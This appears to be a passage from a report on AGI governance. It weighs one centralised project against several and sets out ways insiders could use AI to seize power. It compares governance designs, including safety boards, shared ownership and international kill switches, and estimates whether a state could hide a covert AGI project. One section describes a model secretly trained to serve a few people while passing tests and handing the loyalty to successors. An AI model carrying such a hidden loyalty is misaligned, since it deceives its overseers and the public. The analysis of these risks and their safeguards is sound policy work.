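The reply was that more projects also mean more attempts at getting alignment right, and that a misaligned system is less dangerous if powerful aligned ones exist to oppose it. If one aligned system were enough to prevent disaster, disaster would require all five projects to fail, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

The truth presumably lies between these extremes. The projects also use similar methods, so they may well succeed or fail together, which would make the number of projects matter less. The answer depends mainly on whether aligned systems could defend against a misaligned one. If attack is much easier than defence, the critic is right to want fewer attempts.

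### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against it

Hadshar and Davidson think the first three benefits are small or uncertain, while centralising would clearly concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any company has today, fewer outsiders able to expose wrongdoing, and closer ties to the government. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, because without close competitors it could sell a weaker model at a high price and keep the best one for itself.

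They worry that a few people could have so much influence that everyone else has little say in what happens after AGI, or that a small group could seize power permanently.

How much this matters depends on how likely misaligned AI is to take over. To take invented numbers, suppose centralising would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of takeover is 10 per cent, centralising removes 2 points of risk and adds 3, so it makes things worse, but if the risk is 40 per cent, it removes 8 and adds 3, so it makes things better. The break-even point is 15 per cent. People who agree on most of the facts can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about the risk of takeover. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 per cent and acknowledge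 that many people put it higher.

One critic said that their whole argument depends on this low estimate, since human dictators only matter if humans can control the AI. They replied that centralising might still be a bad idea even if the estimate were much higher, because it could intensify the race with China and so *increase* the risk of takeover. That is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend mostly on how China would react, which is also uncertain.

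The two risks are also connected. Someone who attempts a coup with AI has to give it a great deal of power and remove the people who could keep it in check, so a secretly misaligned system may end up in charge.

They list several other ways they could be wrong. Regulation of competing companies might fail. China might lack the chips to speed up. They had not seen a convincing plan for a single project with effective checks, but somebody might design one. They also think the quality of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several, which is a reason to spend more effort on the design than on the number of projects.

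Some people favour an early, careful merger because they think centralisation is inevitable. Hadshar and Davidson agree that this would be better than a late merger, but they doubt that centralisation is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily only one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. Governments can also get what they need through contracts, as they do with weapons manufacturers.

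The first company to automate its research might pull so far ahead that no other project mattered. One proposal would require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of older models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of its best one. This would limit the lead, but it would also make the security problem harder by putting powerful weights in more hands.

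### How insiders could seize power

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed many people's help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run ministries, and technicians have to keep the power on. Any of them can refuse, resign or warn others. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

General AI could remove this protection by doing these people's work. A leader would no longer need loyal people to find opponents, break into networks, or administer the country. Drones and robots could eventually replace many soldiers and police officers. The leader would need only obedient systems and a way to stop opponents from using comparable ones.

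In 2025, Davidson and colleagues described three ways in which AI could make such a coup possible.

A head of state could order the armed forces to use AI that is openly loyal to one person, the commander-in-chief. Each step might look like ordinary modernisation, since soldiers already take orders from a chain of command. But some soldiers would refuse an illegal order, such as to fire on a crowd or arrest the members of a court, while a system built only to obey would carry it out. This route is most natural for a head of state, who already has the authority to decide what the military uses.

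A company leader, or a few engineers with enough access, could give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to behave normally while secretly serving them. The model might pass every test and then be deployed in ministries, banks and the armed forces. If the company used it to build the next model, it could pass on its loyalty without further human help. Nobody outside would see a threat until the model acted. The conspirators would need to hide the training data and keep the model from accidentally revealing its loyalty in any of millions of conversations.

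A few people might have exclusive access to a system far better than anyone else's. With the equivalent of many thousands of expert staff, they could look for flaws in military networks, design weapons, plan a political campaign or work out whom to bribe, all without planting anything in the army's software. Either a company executive or an official running a secret government project could do this. The official would be especially able to if classification rules kept other officials away.

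These routes can combine. A head of state might use exclusive access to plan a coup and loyal military systems to carry it out.

The main doubt is whether the plotters would have enough physical force. AGI, as defined in this report, does cognitive work, and software alone isn't enough to hold a country whose army is still mostly human. Building enough drones and robots takes factories, suppliers and time, and many people would notice. A few weeks of exclusive access might therefore be too short, unless cyberattacks or persuasion were enough. The danger is greater if armed forces have already automated themselves for other reasons, because then the plotters need to control only the software.

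### Whether several projects would prevent a coup

Competition helps most against hidden loyalties and exclusive access. Rival developers have the skill to examine a suspect model and a commercial reason to publish what they find. They can also supply comparable AI to the courts, the legislature and the public, so the plotters are not the only ones with expert help.

One reader doubted that rivals would share their best systems, since a handful of companies might all prefer to keep them. The reply was that any one of them could decide to sell, and that they all need revenue eventually. The leading companies currently sell strong models at competitive prices, which supports the reply. But a company that had automated its research might make more money by using its best model than by selling it (see the section on secret development).

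Competition does less to restrain a head of state, who can buy from any company willing to sell. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made the uses it objected to politically harder, but the government still had a supplier. A president might also have emergency powers over every company in the country.

More companies also means more executives who could try to plant a hidden loyalty. A race between several projects can end with one so far ahead that the others no longer provide much of a check. Having several projects therefore protects against a company leader as long as none is far ahead, but it offers only weak protection against a government that can command them all.

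### Safeguards against a coup

Some safeguards would help however many projects there are. Developers can train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and publish the rules models follow so outsiders can check them. Auditors can search the training data for hidden loyalties and test whether a model behaves differently towards particular people. A company can require several people to approve any change to a model, keep records that no executive can delete, and make sure nobody has private use of an unrestricted version.

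The obvious remedy for exclusive access is to share it. A developer could give the legislature, the courts and several government agencies access to the same capabilities as the executive. Armed forces could buy AI from more than one supplier, so that a single corrupted model could not control every weapon, and require the AI to obey the law as well as the chain of command.

A centralised project could also face limits on its right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest. They also describe a project that would do only the initial training and safety testing, then give private companies access to models nearly as good as its best. The companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. This would spread the benefits widely, but the project would still have the most capable system first.

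Most of these ideas are hard to enforce. Competition forces a company to sell access, whereas a monopoly does so because a rule requires it, and whoever controls the monopoly may be able to change the rule. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power. A safeguard is more likely to last if it takes effect early, while the project still depends on people who can refuse to cooperate, and if some of its enforcers do not work for the project's head.

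### A Manhattan-style programme

In the simplest version of a single project, the US government owns the models and a small group of officials decides how to use them, mostly in secret. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for anyone worried about concentrated power, because even the vice president, Harry Truman, learned about it only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president.

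Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, give four objections to this approach:

- Secret, militarised development would destroy public trust. They compare it to nuclear power, which they say has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but never escaped its association with weapons.
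- It would put power in very few hands, and democracy depends on spreading it out.
- It would encourage a race that favours China, which is expanding its electricity generation five times as fast as the United States.
- It treats AGI as a "wonder weapon" that wins by existing, when a country will gain more from using AI across its whole economy.

The fourth objection is the most important and the most open to dispute. It is right if AGI resembles electricity, which made countries rich over decades as they learned to use it, but it is much weaker if automated research gives the first project a decisive lead before the technology spreads, a case Chessen and Martell do not answer.

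They prefer a programme modelled on Apollo, which was public and civilian. It would fund safety research, unfashionable approaches to AGI, energy, education and shared data, and help small businesses adopt AI. This is more a plan for spending money than for controlling AGI. It doesn't settle who would own the most capable model or who could stop its training. The government could carry out most of it while several companies continued to compete.

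### Brakes for a centralised project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features to make a centralised project less dangerous if the United States builds one, but takes no position on whether it should. The most important is a civilian board of technical experts. The others are a system for escalating warnings, procedures for pausing, internal audit, a division to follow rivals' progress, research on verifying treaties, and limits on automated research.

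Congress would give this board binding authority to approve or reject training at each new level of computing power, and each major internal use of a model. She bases the design on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only make recommendations. That board has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

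The project would pause before the main training run, after it, before internal deployment and before giving a model new permissions. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. If the board had five members and required a two-thirds vote, any two members could block the project from continuing.

Pausing a training run would be much easier than resuming it. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not manipulate them. The employee would then have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams, perhaps within an hour, and more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. Toyota similarly lets factory workers stop the production line. The president could also order a halt.

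Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a formal dissent channel, where a representative would argue for them to keep them anonymous. A team with no responsibility for managing the risk would estimate it at every checkpoint.

This design guards well against accidents. It removes a weakness of company safety policies, which often let a developer lower its standards if a rival gets ahead. But the science it needs does not exist yet. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that somebody may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make a convincing safety case for them, so she expects pauses.

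The board would do much less to prevent a coup. She leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her paper, and limits the board to technical safety so that it does not become too powerful itself. The board could not veto a safe and obedient model on the grounds that a president wanted to misuse it.

### A company anyone can invest in

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide be able to buy their shares. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate safety and could halt development, but would promise not to nationalise the companies or confiscate their profits. Bostrom does not take a position on whether one company or several would be better. He argues that wide ownership would give powerful people, including some in rival countries, a reason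 to protect the project instead of attacking or seizing it.

The model uses existing institutions, such as company law and stock exchanges, and is fairly close to current practice, so a government could adopt it quickly. It would also create two centres of power, because neither the company nor the government could do everything it wanted alone.

Bostrom argues that his model is fairer than a US project, even one that Americans controlled equally. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *f* of the world shares something equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *f*. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a US project scores

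$$1 - 0.042 \approx 0.96.$$

He estimates that global share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

The comparison works better for profits than for control. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares, with 1 vote per share for ordinary investors and perhaps 1,000 for founders and other key parties. If the founders held 1 per cent of the shares, all in the 1,000-vote class, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely too, but the example shows how easily a company can share its profits with the world while a few people keep control.

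He also suggests a way for foreign investors to defend themselves. Each of *M* countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the company's American data centres, which would keep running only while at least *N* messages arrived. If nine countries hold keys and any six should be able to stop the project, *N* must be four, because only three messages arrive when six countries withhold theirs.

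Wide ownership would not by itself prevent hidden loyalties in a model, because shareholders know little about what engineers put into it. Bostrom also accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow in a rapid take-off, when much would depend on the people who happened to hold key positions. He suggests that the company meet regularly with a government task force or have officials work inside it. But closer ties would make the company and the government less able to check each other.

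### A project run by democracies

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a treaty organisation modelled on Intelsat, which countries set up to build a global network of communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.

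The organisation would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the organisation's permission. The largest models have probably passed that limit already, but the organisation could change it.

Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would have 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, with 10 per cent reserved for countries that follow the rules and 23 per cent for later investors. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including deploying a model, publishing its weights and deciding what values it should have, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any major decision but would need allies to pass one. With all eight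 other founders it would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over the two-thirds required.

The draft treaty does not list starting a training run among the major decisions. The United States could apparently order one alone, as long as it followed a safety policy that had passed with two-thirds of the votes.

Two technical measures would make it harder for any country to take over. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights. The note suggests Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each country holds one point on the line. Any two countries can draw the line and find the secret, but one point alone reveals nothing. More complicated curves can require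 three or more countries. This protects stored weights, but somebody has to put them back together to run the model, and a host country could try to copy them then.

The author thinks an international project is the best feasible option, but is not confident of this and has become more hesitant since first writing the note. The main worries are that decisions would be slow, that the form of government is untested, and that power would be more concentrated than it would be among well-regulated companies. The United States might also refuse to let other countries switch off its project. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

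The designs put the power to stop in very different places:

| Design | Who decides? | Who owns the models? | Who can stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan-style programme | The president and a few officials | The US government | The president |
| The same, with Hastings-Woodhouse's features | The board on technical safety, officials on how to use the models | The US government | Staff for a short time, the president, or the board |
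| Bostrom's model | Company executives and boards, within government rules | Investors around the world | The company, its host government and perhaps a group of countries with keys |
| International project of democracies | Member states, with 52 per cent of votes for the United States | The organisation, on behalf of its investors | Leaders of the founding members |

Only the last two give anyone outside the United States a direct way to stop an American president who has taken control of the project. But a foreign leader could also use the switch as a bargaining tool, or a hacker could impersonate one. A remote switch also conflicts with good security. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks, which rules out such a switch, so the countries in Bostrom's scheme might have to send people to deliver their messages.

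## Whether a state could hide an AGI project

The international designs in the previous section work only if other countries know that the project exists. A state might instead run a covert project, whose existence is secret. It could also announce a project but conceal its progress, or operate a data centre openly but lie about its purpose, for example by claiming that the chips serve ordinary customers.

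A state would find it harder to hide an AGI project's existence than its progress or purpose. With present methods, developing general AI takes a great many chips, and somebody may notice the buildings, electricity use and cooling they require. Satellite images would not show the project's test results or the state's intentions.

### Two secret programmes

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and built towns for them. Most of these workers did not know what they were making. Congress paid for the project through vague items in the army's budget, and only a handful of congressional leaders knew what the money was for. Germany never learned how large the project was. When the bomb fell on Hiroshima, German physicists in British custody at first refused to believe the news.

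The United States failed to keep the Manhattan Project secret from the Soviet Union. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin about it. Two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, later gave the Soviets details of the bomb's design, apparently without knowing about each other. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb in 1949.

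A state can therefore hide a project's purpose from a huge workforce and still lose the secret through two people who understand the work. A covert AI project might need far fewer people and so have fewer potential spies, but a single leak could do more damage. Soviet engineers who had the bomb's design still needed years to produce plutonium, whereas someone who stole a copy of the model weights would need only enough chips to run them. Unlike a project today, the Manhattan Project also had no satellites to hide from, and German aircraft could not photograph its sites in Tennessee.

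Flyorov's clue, a sudden halt in publication, might still point to a secret project in some countries. American companies already publish little about their methods, so their silence would be weak evidence. But foreign analysts would notice if a Chinese developer suddenly stopped publishing its models, although the developer might have stopped only for commercial reasons.

The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme mainly by disguising its purpose. In 1972 it signed a treaty banning biological weapons. It then set up Biopreparat, whose official job was to develop medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat did develop some, but it also secretly worked on weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the treaty had no inspection system.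 Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

Biopreparat lasted so long because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. AI chips are at least as versatile, since the chips that serve a company's customers can also train a new model or run automated researchers. But germ weapons need little space or electricity, while a large AI project uses as much power as a city. The AI project is therefore easier to find, though it may be no easier to identify.

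### The size of a covert project

Suppose a state wants to hide AI chips with the combined computing power of 500,000 Nvidia H100s. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, these chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in about two months, enough to train a model comparable in scale to some of today's largest public ones.

Epoch AI tracks 96 large data centres, mostly in the United States, and estimates the computing capacity and power of each. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has the most computing capacity, 1.112 million H100e. Its computing equipment draws 946 megawatts (MW), or about 0.85 kilowatts (kW) per H100e. At the same efficiency, the covert project would need

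$$500{,}000 \times 0.85\ \text{kW} = 425\ \text{MW}.$$

Whether a state could hide an AGI project depends on the chips. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for four of the largest sites and one smaller site. The smaller site's figures come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which also projects the site's growth.

| Site | Capacity (H100e) | Power of computing equipment | Power per H100e | Power for 500,000 H100e |
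|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 0.85 kW | 425 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 0.81 kW | 405 MW |
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1.27 kW | 635 MW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 MW | 0.83 kW | 415 MW |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.19 kW | 595 MW |
| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 904,000 | 395 MW | 0.44 kW | 220 MW |

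Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent, which raises the 425 MW site's demand to between 510 and 640 MW. A project that relied on Chinese chips would probably need more power. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a computing system from 2025, provides roughly 300 H100e and draws about 560 kW, so providing 500,000 H100e with these systems would take more than 900 MW before cooling. Huawei's later chips are presumably more efficient.

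The site would also cost about $19 billion for 425 MW of server power, based on the typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A large state could hide that expense in a defence budget more easily than it could hide the building work. Among the sites Epoch AI was tracking in 2025, construction took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of total power. A smaller site might take less time, but foreign analysts would probably still have months to notice it.

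As chips become more efficient, the same amount of computing power becomes easier to hide. If the Omaha projection is right, 500,000 H100e will need about half as much power in late 2028 as they would at Colossus 2. But that much computing power will probably also be less useful for competing with open projects. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100e, five times as many as the covert project has. To keep up, the state would have to keep adding chips, which would make the project harder to hide again.

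### What outsiders can see

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what analysts look for in commercial satellite photographs. A large data centre has one or more big, flat-roofed halls, usually with an electrical substation nearby and rows of backup generators along the walls. Its cooling towers have large round fans that are easy to recognise from above. A warehouse may be the same size, but it has loading bays and trucks instead of cooling equipment. Pictures taken over several months show how quickly the site is growing.

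Cooling is especially useful to analysts because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. Removing 510 MW of heat by evaporation alone would take about 210 kilograms of water a second, or seven Olympic swimming pools a day. Most sites combine several cooling methods, but all of them have to release the heat somewhere. Epoch AI measures the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power a site can use, then checks the result against permits and company statements.

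Heat can also show whether a site is running. DataCentreNews UK reports that the satellite company SatVu takes thermal images by day and night, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu says the images give an objective view of activity, although it has a commercial interest in saying so.

But satellite images do not show the chips inside a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that analysts could not easily work out the number of chips, their type or their power use from such images. In its own study, the Federation still considers the images good enough for broad estimates of capacity. The external clues also vary between sites. The substation may be indoors in hot countries, some cooling equipment is indoors too, and the power station may be many kilometres away.

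Finding an unknown site is much harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI usually locates sites from news reports, permits or company announcements, and a covert project would publish none of these. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so a private group searching China without such leads would pay at least $144 million for a single set covering all 9.6 million square kilometres. Intelligence agencies have their own satellites, but they still have to pick one site out of thousands of factories and warehouses.

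Small sites are the easiest to miss. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Such centres may be in ordinary buildings in cities. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* notes that going underground helps conceal military activity. It would help conceal a data centre too, though the site would still need power and cooling from outside.

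Electricity records would help expose a hidden project only if they were local. China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and a 600 MW site running constantly would use about 0.05 per cent of that. Nobody would notice it in national statistics, but a new high-voltage line to a place with no obvious customer might attract attention.

Purchasing records can reveal what an army wants to buy. The Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters report on several hundred Chinese military tenders that Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, had collected over six months. Reuters also found notices and patents showing demand for Huawei chips among organisations linked to the military, although it could not verify every tender Cheung had seen. These documents were public, so they mostly show purchases that the army did not mind revealing. Companies also sell this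 kind of research, including Strider, which worked with the non-profit SCSP on *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a map of Chinese AI data centres and the organisations involved in them.

A state cannot be sure its project is still secret just because nobody has accused it. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* describes how private analysts published evidence of new Chinese missile silos. The American military then all but confirmed the discovery. It had probably known about the sites for a long time and may have kept quiet to protect its sources. A rival's intelligence agency may likewise learn of a covert AI project long before the public does.

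### A suspicion about Beijing

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster identifies a possible site for a hidden project. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, but wrote in a personal capacity. Beijing Military City is a high-security complex of about 1,500 acres in the south-west of the capital, and the Financial Times has reported signs of underground construction there. Webster points out that a military command centre would explain the guards and secrecy, and that a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

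This is speculation. Webster says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, and that his own search was preliminary and not a specialist's. The features he lists would be just as likely if the complex were only a command centre. He adds that a covert project would try to conceal the evidence, which is true, but the same could be said of any secure site. A power supply or cooling system much too large for a headquarters would be better evidence.

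### Hiding what the chips are for

A state could do secret AI work in a publicly known data centre. A site with a million H100e could use half of them to serve customers and the rest to train a military model. Outsiders would struggle to notice, since Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses the chips even at ordinary commercial sites. For example, it lists Google DeepMind as the likely user of Google Omaha but marks this as speculative.

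More people would probably have to know about this arrangement than about a model hidden inside a company. The data centre's owner would see that half its chips were earning nothing, and paying customers might run short of capacity. A government can order a company to keep quiet, but a single insider can still reveal the secret, as happened when a senior member of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, left the country.

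Outsiders sometimes disagree about a country's aims even when its plans are public. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI and wanted to use AI to improve many industries. By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* says that Beijing and several provinces have written AGI into local initiatives since 2020, and that a national plan from August 2025 includes targets linked to it. Both could be partly right, because the foundation also says that China wants both breakthroughs and wide use of AI. Since experts disagree even about published plans, a satellite photograph of a data centre will not settle what a government intends to do with it.

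A project's progress is the easiest part to hide from satellites, so rivals need human or electronic spying to follow it. This spying may be fairly successful against the United States. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes a 2025 report that circulated inside the White House and concluded that the new American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese spying. A secret American project could avoid some of these weaknesses by starting with much better security, but it would probably use many of the same suppliers and staff.

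AI may make a secret project either easier or harder to detect. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also flood the world with disinformation and noise, which would make human sources more important. The article also suggests that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, which would make those sources harder to meet. A state with the best AI might therefore find it easier to hide its lead.

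### Where the chips would come from

A state without its own advanced chip industry would have to import chips, which creates records and witnesses abroad. China's three main sources are smuggled foreign chips, chips made at home, and chips its companies already own.

Smuggling is well documented, but its scale is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At that middle rate, if each chip was equal to an H100 and the covert project took them all, it would need about three and a half years to collect the required 500,000. Most of the chips presumably went to ordinary companies. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At roughly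 $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or 1 per cent of the project's requirement.

These figures are now out of date, and they count only what investigators found or could estimate. They suggest that smuggling could supply a useful research cluster, but that supplying a whole AGI project would take either several years or a much larger network, with more brokers and shipping agents who could expose it.

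Domestic production is easier to keep secret, because a factory can supply a hidden site without sending chips across a border. But China has struggled to make enough chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had a reason to present the controls as effective, and output has probably grown since. A covert project would also have to take chips from companies that badly want them.

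Diverting chips that are already in the country avoids both problems, but their current users would lose them. *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (The Star, 2026) reports a Chinese ministry's official total of 1,882 exaflops, or 1.882 × 10²¹ operations a second. If the ministry counted operations the way AI companies usually do, that is about 1.9 million H100e, and the covert project would take more than a quarter of it. Such a large share would be hard to divert without the companies noticing.

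That headline's comparison is misleading. It sets the official total against the Top500, a list of supercomputers that owners submit voluntarily. The list ranks them on arithmetic that is more precise and slower than most AI work uses. The gap shows how little an outsider can learn about China's computing capacity from the Top500. It is not evidence of a secret stockpile, since the Chinese government published the larger number itself.

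### Training spread over many sites

Developers prefer to train a model in one place because the chips constantly exchange results. Webster relies on this when he argues that a covert project would want a single huge campus. But developers can also train one model across several sites by having each site work on different data and then combining the results. Slow connections between the sites waste some of the computing power.

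Splitting the project across several sites makes each one less conspicuous, but the chips still need at least as much electricity in total, and the state has more buildings to guard and more staff to keep quiet. A few medium-sized sites would probably be a reasonable compromise, so a search only for giant campuses could miss a covert project.

Splitting an AGI project among very small sites would be a hard way to keep it secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, has proposed requiring registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers an attempt to evade this rule by keeping every site below the limit and connecting the sites over the internet. Reaching the equivalent of 500,000 H100s that way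 would take more than 31,000 sites, each with equipment that technicians must install and repair, and it is very unlikely that none of those technicians would ever talk.

MIRI's researcher built a simulator to estimate how well such a network could train a model, and found that the original limit left a loophole. The proposed rule now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. By the researcher's estimate, cheating would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites under the new rule. The estimate could be far off because it extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. Better training methods could also reduce the handicap of slow connections.

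### The estimate behind *AI 2040: Plan A*

The most detailed public estimate of a covert project comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation for what governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, track the world's AI chips, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can audit. In one branch, China cheats by running a covert project. The project is underneath a hydroelectric dam, according to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay critical of the plan.

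The project in that branch has about 500,000 H100e. One of the scenario's authors compares this with some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, so the covert project has

$$\frac{500{,}000}{200{,}000{,}000} = 0.25\%$$

of the total. About half of the world's chips are working on AI research and development by then, and the covert project's share of those is equivalent to 0.5 per cent.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects considers what China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and both sides were competent. It estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That is between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100e out of 200 million. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100e, three times the size of the project in the scenario,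 but it doesn't account for the chance of later discovery.

Other descriptions of the plan use rounder numbers. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, using customer records and the fact that most are in enormous data centres. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. These figures are not independent confirmation of the estimate, because they come from people who worked on the same scenario. Members of the team also had different intuitions about covert projects and describe their remaining uncertainty as substantial.

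**What the estimate assumes.** The range assumes the deal is in place. Before the deal, nobody has a complete list of the world's chips, and the two countries don't jointly control new ones. A state that began years earlier, or that never signed, might hide a larger share. "Unambiguous evidence" is also a demanding standard. American analysts might find a suspicious power line and an unexplained gap in customer records long before they could prove anything, as their predecessors did with Sverdlovsk. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* similarly notes that a person still has to decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or part of a covert project.

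**Whether so few chips would be enough.** One reply in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, evidently by one of the scenario's authors, says that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading developers had before the deal. The reply gives the project roughly a 10 per cent chance of secretly reaching AI better than top human experts before 2040. Alexander also says the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

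The main objection is that algorithms spread even when chips do not. Plan A makes this worse in one respect, because it requires AI companies to publish their research, which a covert project can also use. Plan A accepts that any new method would go straight to a covert project.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose published algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the normal rate that Stix and colleagues assumed. A project with a thirtieth of the computing power could then match the leading developers' old performance after *t* years, where

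$$3^{t} = 30 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 30}{\ln 3} \approx 3.1\ \text{years}.$$

If the deal slowed algorithmic improvement to 1.5 times a year, the same catch-up would take 8.4 years. This estimate ignores any chips the project gains or loses, and matching the developers' position before the deal may still leave the project well short of general AI. But a covert project that seems to have far too few chips could become dangerous in a few years if algorithms keep improving quickly.

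Under the deal proposed in the scenario, governments would slow algorithmic progress by steering companies towards gains that come from using more chips, which a covert project cannot copy. They would also favour improvements that are hard to pass on, such as large collections of practice tasks or software designed for particular hardware. One supporter of this approach claimed in a discussion that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power. If so, published methods would help a small project much less than the calculation suggests, but the figure is only a commenter's estimate.

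A sudden breakthrough would be harder to deal with. One critic expects researchers to discover a method for producing superhuman AI on modest hardware, and therefore wants governments to restrict the spread of research. Another commenter pointed out that a human brain might need only about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the theoretical speed of one H100. On that assumption, half a million H100e could run half a million brain-like systems, if anyone knew how to build one. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, so this does not show that such a method is close. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and that huge improvements that work with few chips have been rare. That is a good reason to expect no breakthrough in any particular year, but it is less reassuring over the decade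 or more that the deal has to last.

Alexander accepts that hidden projects will become harder to detect over time. He writes that once somebody can train a dangerous system on an ordinary university's computers, agreements that do not rely on trust become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few machines.

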